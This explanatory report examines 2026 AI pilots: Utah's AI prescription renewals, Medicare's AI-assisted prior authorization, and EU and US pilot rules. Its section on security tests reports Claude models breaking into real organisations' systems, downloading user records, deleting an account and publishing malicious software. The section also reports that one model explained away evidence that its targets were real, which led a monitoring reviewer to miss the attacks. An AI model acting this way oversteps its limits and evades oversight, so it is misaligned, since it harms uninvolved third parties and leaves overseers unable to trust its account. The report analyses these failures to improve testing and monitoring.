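Phase one is therefore good at finding gross faults but poor at finding rarer ones. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients would injure 100 people a year in a service that handled 100,000. Phase two would probably reveal such a harm, but physicians review its 1,000 cases only after the pharmacy has the prescription, so on average one patient would be hurt. The state would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

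These limits also apply only to the average patient. Three of the first 250 patients might take apixaban, an anticoagulant on the list that can cause serious bleeding. The 3/n shortcut fails for so few patients, but under the full formula, three cases without harm are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 63%. The pilot as a whole could look safe while providing almost no information about its most dangerous drugs.

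Phase three would add evidence slowly. At its 2026 pace, the AI completes fewer than 70 requests a month, so a 10% sample would give physicians at most seven a month to review. At that rate, collecting 3,000 reviewed cases would take more than 35 years. Use would presumably grow once renewals became automatic, but so would the number of patients exposed to an undiscovered fault.

### Harm that takes longer than a review

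All of this assumes that someone recognises a harm when it happens. In phase one, physicians review renewals before patients take any of the renewed supply, so they can catch a bad decision, such as a missed drug interaction, but not an injury that develops later.

Prednisone, a steroid on the list, can thin the bones over months of use. A patient might renew it four times, reporting no problems each time, and four reviewers might each approve a record that looks sensible. The patient would be counted as unharmed in the pilot's figures, then break a hip two years later. Even 10,000 such reviews would not detect this harm, because under the rule of three a case counts as harmless if no harm has appeared by the time of counting.

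The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned the state in a letter that people who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times patients can renew before they see a clinician in person or by video, though the text does not give the limit.

The pilot's arrangements for finding harm afterwards are weaker. Doctronic must report complaints and any bad health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", and patients can complain to the state. But a patient whose kidneys slowly worsen may not connect this with a renewal, and the hospital that treats the problem has no reason to inform Doctronic. It is therefore less reassuring that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident by about three months into the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial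 Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

A better test would follow patients through their medical records and compare them with patients who renewed in the usual way. That could also show benefits, which the state had not yet measured robustly, according to the status page. The state postponed most outcome measures to later phases, once it had more evidence of safety. People who run out of medicine can also be badly harmed, so the service may prevent more injuries than it causes, but comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' opinions cannot show whether it does.

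### What the system can see

The dispute over health records is about what information each decision is based on. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public materials to show that the AI had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If reviewing physicians rely on what the AI gathered, they may miss the same things, and their agreement with the AI would then be weak evidence that a renewal was safe.

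The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options: requiring either access to a patient's record or a free video visit, encouraging one of these while letting patients decline, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It recommends the second option, with a record of why patients decline.

The memorandum makes a reasonable case for this. Ordinary renewals are often rushed too, with a covering clinician working through a queue of requests. Utah already allows pharmacists to give an emergency refill based on dispensing history alone. A strict requirement might also exclude people without a regular doctor, who may need the service most. One estimate puts them at about 22% of adults in Utah.

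But the memorandum also acknowledges that missing information matters most in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers. Unlike a short emergency refill, a Doctronic renewal can last 90 days, and patients can then renew again.

The state argues that full records would add only modest protection, largely because its drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory values on file, and that those taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If these drugs are safe to renew only with recent test results, the list has not removed the need for records. Requiring records for the riskier drugs and encouraging them for the rest would fit the state's evidence better than one rule for all 190 drugs.

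### The request to suspend the pilot

The licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that each refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that people with medical backgrounds should review such pilots before they begin. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot.

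The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. It also noted that the board's role is advisory and that a physician was still approving every renewal.

This last point is a good reason not to stop phase one, when the AI could do little harm unless a physician missed its mistake. It doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which most patients would receive a renewal that no physician had seen. The board would have been well qualified to say what evidence was needed before those phases began. Doctronic had even promised in its proposal to share its performance results with the board, which makes it harder to defend not consulting the board before launch.

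The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and Utah lists several changes to the pilot: outside validation of the company's data, stronger requirements on health records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. The drug was probably flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, which the May memorandum had proposed removing. The memorandum had also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped a patient's claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

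Utah is meanwhile extending the approach to decisions with less history behind them than renewals. In October it approved an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's new round of health pilots includes outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

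## Medicare's AI-assisted treatment approvals: a pilot patients did not choose

In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled, began to require advance approval for certain treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI. Patients in Utah could see a doctor instead of using the AI, but patients in this pilot have no such choice. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), will run until the end of 2031. Delay is the clearest unintended consequence so far.

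About 6.4 million people in those states have traditional Medicare, which the government manages directly. About 207,500 of them received one of the affected treatments in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Nobody asked patients for their consent, and they have few ways to avoid the pilot. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer in KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, may go to Kansas for his back injections. Patients could also switch to a private Medicare Advantage plan, but nearly everyone in those plans needs advance approval for some services too.

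### From request to payment

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or risk not being paid for it. Private insurers routinely use it to limit unnecessary care, but traditional Medicare rarely did. WISeR applies it to 13 types of service that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers prone to fraud or waste. The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain. Others include nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot excludes services that would put patients at substantial risk if significantly delayed, according to RISE's *Medicare WISeR prior authorization pilot program causing care delays*, so CMS evidently foresaw that approvals might delay care.

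Each state has one contractor. A doctor's staff upload medical records to the contractor's website, and the AI can quickly approve a request that meets the criteria. Jeremy Friese, who heads Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. That figure excludes requests where the data falls short, so it isn't the AI's overall approval rate. A human clinician must review any request before the contractor refuses it. After an approval, the doctor's office gets a tracking number, which it needs to schedule the procedure and get paid.

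CMS pays the contractors a percentage of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare's regular claims contractors get only the cost of their reviews. CMS also scores WISeR contractors on speed and accuracy, but a low score reduces their pay by only 5–10%, according to agency records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

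A penalty that small may not deter wrongful refusals. Suppose a contractor rightly refuses 1,000 requests of equal value, then wrongly refuses another 200 that nobody appeals. Its pay rises by 20% before the penalty and is still 8% higher after the full 10% penalty. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a contractor, which may be a stronger deterrent.

### How long patients wait

The most detailed figures on delay come from the Washington state hospital association's April survey of 16 hospitals, reported in Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Contractors are supposed to answer within three days, or one day in urgent cases, but the University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15–20 days. Nearly 100 of their patients were waiting for injections. Across the surveyed hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks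 took four to eight weeks.

The report describes some of these numbers carelessly. Its text gives the old two-week figure as the time to approval, but its table gives it as the time to complete a procedure. The table is more likely to be right, because most of these treatments needed no approval before 2026. Another table labels the one- and three-day targets as "pre-WISeR" approval times, which cannot be right for the same reason.

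The survey also covers only one state and one contractor, Virtix Health, and the hospitals have an interest in getting rid of the paperwork. Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot. The report doesn't give results for each hospital or explain how the hospitals measured their waits.

Internal records support the complaint, though, and the people who wrote them had less reason to exaggerate. Status reports from the first few months show contractors missing the 72-hour limit on many requests, according to EFF, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Three weeks later CMS wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters.

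CMS told members of Congress that contractors were deciding requests within about one to three days. In a letter to the agency, Rep. DelBene and 30 other House Democrats objected that this figure seemed to cover only the contractor's decision, not the wait for a tracking number (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

| Reported time | Source | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 days | CMS | From request to the contractor's decision |
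| 15–20 days | University of Washington hospitals | From request to the hospital receiving an answer |
| Up to 23 days | CMS letter to Genzeon | Age of cases still awaiting a decision letter |
| 4–8 weeks | Washington hospital survey | Time to complete the procedure |
| 83 days | Internal status report | One unanswered request |

CMS and the hospitals could both be right. If a contractor decides in three days and its letter takes another two weeks to arrive, CMS would count the request as on time even though the patient waited 17 days. A CMS spokesperson told Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, that requests sent through one of Medicare's regular contractors may take longer.

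The spokesperson also said in April that the agency had no evidence of inappropriate refusals. Yet on 17 March, according to Hanson, CMS had written to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS clearly had a reason to look for evidence, even if the patterns alone did not show that refusals were inappropriate.

### Fewer treatments

In February KFF estimated that WISeR's first-year impact would probably be modest. The services made up 5.3% of Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' care (Part B) in 2024, and few patients used them. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the spending on these services, mainly because their price had risen sharply, and prior authorization doesn't affect prices. CMS also cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide on the day WISeR began, and expected this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. Anyone who simply compared spending before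 and after January would credit the pilot with savings from the price cut.

The first controlled study avoided this problem by counting treatments and comparing the trend with that in other states. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett analysed health records from before the launch and the six months after it. Injections fell by 15% relative to the trend in those states and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

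The researchers also checked services that CMS had planned to include but never did. If use of these had fallen too, something other than WISeR might have been responsible. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reproduces the raw figures, which show that use of these services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a relative drop of about 7%. Injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere, a relative drop of about 18%. The relative drop in the services that were never included was not statistically significant and may be noise. If it was real, other causes could explain over a third of the raw drop in injections, so the study's figures of 15% and 20% are best treated as rough.

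If the number of patients fell by 15%, about 31,000 fewer people a year would receive one of these treatments in the six states. The true number may be smaller because many people have several injections a year and might have skipped only one. The effect on injections also shrank, from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get approval, or patients whose March injections were delayed may have received them in April.

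CMS wants less use of these services, but a drop alone doesn't show that the pilot is succeeding, because use also falls when patients give up on treatment that would have helped them. Neprash said the study could not yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

### Four possible causes

The delays and refusals could come from the AI, the new approval requirement, poor administration by the contractors (in their staffing and software), or the way CMS pays them. The evidence is strongest for poor administration.

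About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Yet in March, doctors in Ohio described waits of weeks, and one reported cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. If automatic approval was still in force then, neither a bad AI judgment nor a refusal motivated by profit could have caused those waits. The New Jersey and Arizona backlogs also involved unsent letters. Zyter told CMS that its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.

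The evidence that the AI is at fault is weaker. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the contractor still refused the procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection, and the refusal referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the AI is making things up, but a hurried human reviewer could make either mistake. Friese told KFF Health News that he hadn't heard of any such errors by the AI.

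Early figures from Texas suggest that human review matters a good deal. Contractor staff or software approved 62% of requests at first, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed. If AI alone made the first decisions, physicians overruled it in most of those cases, but the published account doesn't say who or what made the first decisions.

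The effect of the payment incentive is harder to assess. In the first three months, Virtix refused more requests in Washington than it approved, as critics of the incentive would expect. The high refusal rate is especially striking because Washington had the lowest use of these services among the six states, at 24 patients per 1,000 compared with 43 in Arizona. But the Texas contractor also earns a share of savings, and it approved 84% of requests. The incentive may increase refusals everywhere, but it can't by itself explain such a large difference between the two companies.

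The pilot's design makes it hard to separate the effects of its parts. In each state, the approval requirement, the AI, a new contractor and the new payment method were introduced together. Each contractor also has its own state, so a difference between contractors could be due to a difference between states. CMS chose the states partly because they were easy to compare with others under the same regular contractor, but this comparison helps to measure only the combined effect of the four changes.

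CMS could isolate the AI's effect by randomly assigning some requests to reviewers who work without it, under the same rules and for the same contractor. It could test the incentive by paying some contractors a flat fee. Even without these experiments, the contractors could show where requests get stuck by publishing how long each step takes, from submission to tracking number. To find out whether the lost care was necessary, independent clinicians could review a random sample of refused and approved requests without knowing which were which, and researchers could follow both groups of patients. The Office of Rep. DelBene asked for many of the timings, and for the share of refusals overturned on appeal, by 15 July.

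### Who could see the harm

CMS was well placed to notice the delays and did so within weeks. It demanded explanations or corrections from four of the six contractors and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. The public learned of this much later. EFF requested records on 29 January, sued in March and in September published about 1,000 pages it had received. The letters were among more than 800 further pages that came out on 27 October, announced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). By then the letter about New Jersey's backlog was nearly nine months old.

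In the meantime, outsiders could not confirm basic facts. Suzan DelBene, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington, said that CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. Virtix denied receiving one, according to Healthcare Dive's *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026).

Much of the secondary harm fell on people outside CMS's view. Washington hospitals hired staff and added hours to handle requests. Virtix let only the employee who submitted a request track it, so a request could stall whenever that person was away. Doctors reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone just to schedule a conversation about a refusal. Jerry Sobel, a pain specialist near Phoenix, said in May that Medicare had still not paid him for nine injections. CMS also faces costs, because more refusals lead to more appeals, which it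 pays its regular contractors to handle.

Patients faced other burdens. Curry spent 10 hours on the road for one injection, and has not gone back for a third appointment that his clinic wanted for paperwork. A New Jersey patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. Michael Edgerly, a retired mailman in Washington, waited more than seven weeks for approval of an injection. He was in too much pain to drive and cancelled an anniversary cruise. After the injection, he could walk again. Andrew Jones, who runs a Washington health system, feared that other patients would turn to addictive painkillers. A doctor who sees one such patient can't tell how common the problem is.

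The researchers could measure the overall effect without data from CMS because they used Epic Cosmos, a database of more than 300 million patient records from across the country. Their results appeared almost ten months after the launch, and the raw counts could not show which patients had needed the care they did not receive. CMS has commissioned its own evaluation and monitoring, according to contracts on EFF's case page. It has far better access to claims and appeals than the researchers had.

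### Attempts to end the pilot

Members of Congress have tried several times to stop WISeR. A House committee voted in September 2025 to block its funding, before the pilot began, but the final spending law did not include the block. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. That finding opened a faster route to repeal, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a repeal resolution.

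Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee unanimously added a ban on funding it to a spending bill. The bill stalled, and the pilot was still running in early December 2026 under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027.

The pilot could also expand to more services. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre that runs it, said in June that the agency was not considering changes to the list of services but would keep assessing whether any were warranted. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF published, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waits like those in Washington could do irreversible harm for some of these services.

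## Security tests in 2026 that harmed outside organisations

In 2026, AI models in security tests broke into the systems of organisations that did not know a test was taking place. The patients in Medicare's pilot had not chosen to take part either, but they knew they were waiting for treatment.

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, tested how well the models could hack before releasing them. The tests had no human subjects. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a piece of secret information, the "flag". The target is invented, but if the test machines are connected to the internet, a model instructed to break into a system may break into a real one. The model also runs without the safeguards that block hacking in released models, because they would hide what it can do.

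Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments for all four exercises that went wrong. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left internet access open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models did not "escape" from anything.

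### Damage to people outside the test

The July report covers three incidents. A fourth appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September.

| Claude model | Harm to outside organisations | Why the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Took control of a machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The computing budget ran out |
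| Opus 4.7 (four runs, same company) | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control program | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

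No tester stepped in during any of the runs described here. The organisations were third parties that had never consented to a test, and the people in their databases had even less connection to the tests. In one run, Opus 4.7 counted 433 users of the company it had attacked.

The harm from Mythos 5 could easily have been worse. It uploaded its software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so anyone could have downloaded it. Anthropic believes all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The only monitoring known to have worked at the time was that of an outside organisation, PyPI, whose security systems removed the package within an hour.

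### Three months in the records

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July it had found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It then contacted the organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

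The search covered 141,006 runs and took only about a day to find incidents that had been in the records for up to three months. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them (Casar (2026)). His criticism seems fair, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

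Random sampling is a poor way to find attacks this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs contained one of the attacks found in July. If reviewers check a random 1% of transcripts, the chance of including at least one of the six is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With a 10% sample the chance is 47%, and to reach 95% they would have to check about 39% of all transcripts. Reviewers could also fail to recognise an attack in a transcript they checked.

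Network logs would have been easier to check. A sealed test should produce no outside traffic except the link to the model, so a single unexpected connection is a warning, whatever the reason for it. Casar asked twice whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reading them. He wrote in September that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Casar notes that a team at OpenAI saw its models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that the significance of this was not escalated.

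### Why the first search missed an incident

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January.

The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had an AI agent search the records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from machines that also turned out to be online. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The oldest incident therefore went undetected for about seven months.

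The harm happened because people were wrong about which machines were connected, and the first search also depended on knowing which ones were. Automated review can read a huge number of records, but it can't find problems in records it isn't given. Searching all the records is slower, but it doesn't require guessing where the problem is.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

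This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding four known cases is a small test. A scan that caught 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The scan's designers also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

### Reviewers that trust the model's account

Anthropic also tested whether two monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was an AI reviewer that reads transcripts afterwards. The other was a live check, from the company's programming tool Claude Code, that can block an action before it happens.

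| Model in the incident | AI reviewer, after the fact | Live check from Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had remarked on the harm | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

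The AI reviewer's worst result was on Mythos 5, the case that worries Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated, and the reviewer accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the reviewer flagged about 50%. But the same change would have hidden the internal model's incident, because little except that model's own remarks revealed the harm. Reviewing each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would be a sensible precaution.

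The filters in Anthropic's released products would have stopped all three runs, so the company was correct when it said in July that its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. But the instructions alone were enough to trigger the filters, so they would have stopped the exercises too. They are therefore of little help to a tester, who needs a monitor that permits hacking inside the exercise and reacts when the model leaves it.

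### Stopping harm while a test is running

A review the next morning could have let the victims know months earlier, but the 15 systems would already have installed the package. There was plenty of time for live monitoring to prevent the installations, because Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. Each incident run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person who received an early alert would probably have had hours to respond.

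A monitor would have had far less time to stop Opus 4.7, which found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses 25 actions later. A person might not have read an alert in that time, so the monitor itself would have needed to block the download.

In its July report, Anthropic lists checks that would have exposed the problem sooner or made it less likely:

- testing every route to the internet before the exercises began
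- monitoring the logs in real time
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly
- telling the model clearly which systems it could and could not attack

In the January incident, the Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times. An alert for a failed attempt to quit would have drawn attention to the run without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

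Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, then resumed both under stricter rules. A new monitor blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Before every evaluation, outside testers must check that the environment is sealed and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since models often look elsewhere when it can't. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but gives no rate. This is a lenient test, because Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents.

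In a separate review of training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings as false alarms and left the flawed environments in use.

Under the new rules, testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds the second statement to be false may conclude that the internet is part of the simulation. Experiments on the transcripts support setting explicit limits. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of reruns, in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice refusing access, and in none when the operator prohibited it.

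Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. It stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the limits came right before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that an instruction given once, at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 actions, might lose its effect. However, the researchers inserted these reminders when the model was already attacking outsiders, and a limit set from the beginning may work better.

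### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) On this reading, Claude attacked real systems because its instructions had misled it into thinking they were simulated. In September the company concluded that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, meaning it departed from what their developers intended. It faulted the models for biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence to suit what they were already doing, and for recklessly pursuing a task despite possible harm.

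The company had changed its mind about how far to trust the models' explanations. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas nobody had asked the original model. But the original had still addressed the question often, describing 72% of the results as part of the simulation.

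In July, Anthropic had also been reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised a real company. But when researchers reran that moment and let the model continue for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases, so the original stop may have been luck.

The two readings are compatible. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still maintains, while the models' faults determined what they did once they were online. The September reading means that testers need to do more than check for an open connection, because they can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal harm if the model explains away signs that it is doing harm.

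Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic released it despite this warning because the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and staff found that version easier to use. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In later simulations designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

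### METR's investigation

Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has argued that such investigations should establish what "motives" drove a model's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

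METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the incidents as of 23 November. It listed a review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the review relied only on the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR also searched its own evaluations for attacks on third parties and reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of any (METR, 2026).

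## What the law requires of a pilot in the European Union and the United States

The rules that the European Union and the United States have written for AI pilots mainly protect the people who take part in a test. They give much less protection to third parties, such as the companies that AI models broke into during the 2026 security tests.

The European rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that binds companies and public bodies. The American rules are in a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, and they bind only those agencies.

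Suppose local employers offer a job centre 20 interview places a month, and 100 claimants (unemployed people living on benefits) want one. Staff currently choose who goes, but the centre wants to try an outside company's tool that ranks claimants by how likely an employer is to hire them. Anyone who ranks too low misses the interview, so these are consequential decisions.

### Getting permission for a test

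Article 60 of the AI Act governs real-world tests of high-risk AI before its release. It covers tests outside "regulatory sandboxes", which are test programmes that an authority sets up and supervises. High-risk AI includes the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). In the Act's terms, the company that built the ranking tool is the provider, and the job centre that uses it is the deployer.

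The provider must send a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the plan as a description of the test's objectives, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, even if nobody there has read the plan. The exception is in countries whose law does not allow approval by silence.

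The provider must also register the test in an EU database. Only the authorities can see the entry unless the provider agrees to publish it (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after notifying the authority.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* gives the conditions for running the test. Qualified people with the authority to act must oversee it. The provider must protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and is liable under existing EU and national law for any damage the test causes. The clause on vulnerable people leaves out poverty and dependence on a service, so it would not cover most of the job centre's claimants, even those who could lose their homes without benefits.

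Another condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The job centre's staff can easily disregard a ranking before they send invitations. But once an employer has hired someone else, nobody can give the claimant that job. The centre could offer the claimant a place at the next month's interviews, although it's debatable whether this would count as an effective reversal.

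If a serious incident happens during the test, the provider must report it and immediately reduce the danger, or else suspend or end the test. This legal stopping rule applies only to grave harm, so it would not stop a test just because claimants were missing interviews they would have done well in.

### Consent and the exception for law enforcement

Article 61 requires the provider to obtain participants' informed consent before the test. It must tell them about the test's nature and objectives and any "possible inconvenience" to them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*. "Inconvenience" understates the loss of a chance of a job, but the Act's definition of informed consent, which Springlex's *Article 61* reproduces, is broader and covers every aspect of the test that matters to the person's decision. The job centre should therefore tell claimants plainly that they may miss out on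 an interview because of the tool.

Under Article 61, people may refuse to take part or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment. Participants must also be told how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded, and be given a dated copy of their consent. Under Article 60, those who withdraw can have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently.

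This right to deletion can distort the results. Suppose 60 claimants volunteer and six of them lose an interview because of the tool, a rate of 10%. If five of the six withdraw and have their data deleted, the records show one such case among 55 people, or 1.8%. The job centre can reduce the problem by keeping an anonymous count of withdrawals and inviting people to explain why they left, as long as they are free not to answer.

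The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, which can test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. In practice this comes close to requiring a shadow test, such as running face-matching software on camera footage without acting on the matches. People tested without consent therefore get a stronger guarantee against harm than volunteers do, but deleting their data makes it hard to check whether the test harmed them.

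A job centre could not use this exception. It may need consent even for a shadow test, because the Act defines testing in real-world conditions by its setting and purpose, regardless of whether anyone acts on the outputs.

### Duties after release

Once a high-risk system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically", according to RGPD's *Article 72*, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider does this to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. This purpose is narrower than that of the New South Wales rule, which also has agencies look for long-term effects on the community.

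Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents within set deadlines (European Commission, *Article 73*). The definition, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), includes incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so secondary harm can count if it is serious enough.

| Serious incident | Latest time to report it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days |
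| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The time limits for reporting start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the oldest of its security incidents, and such a deadline would not have started until then. For cumulative harm, the deadline may never start, for example if the job centre's tool ranks the same man just below the cut-off every month for a year.

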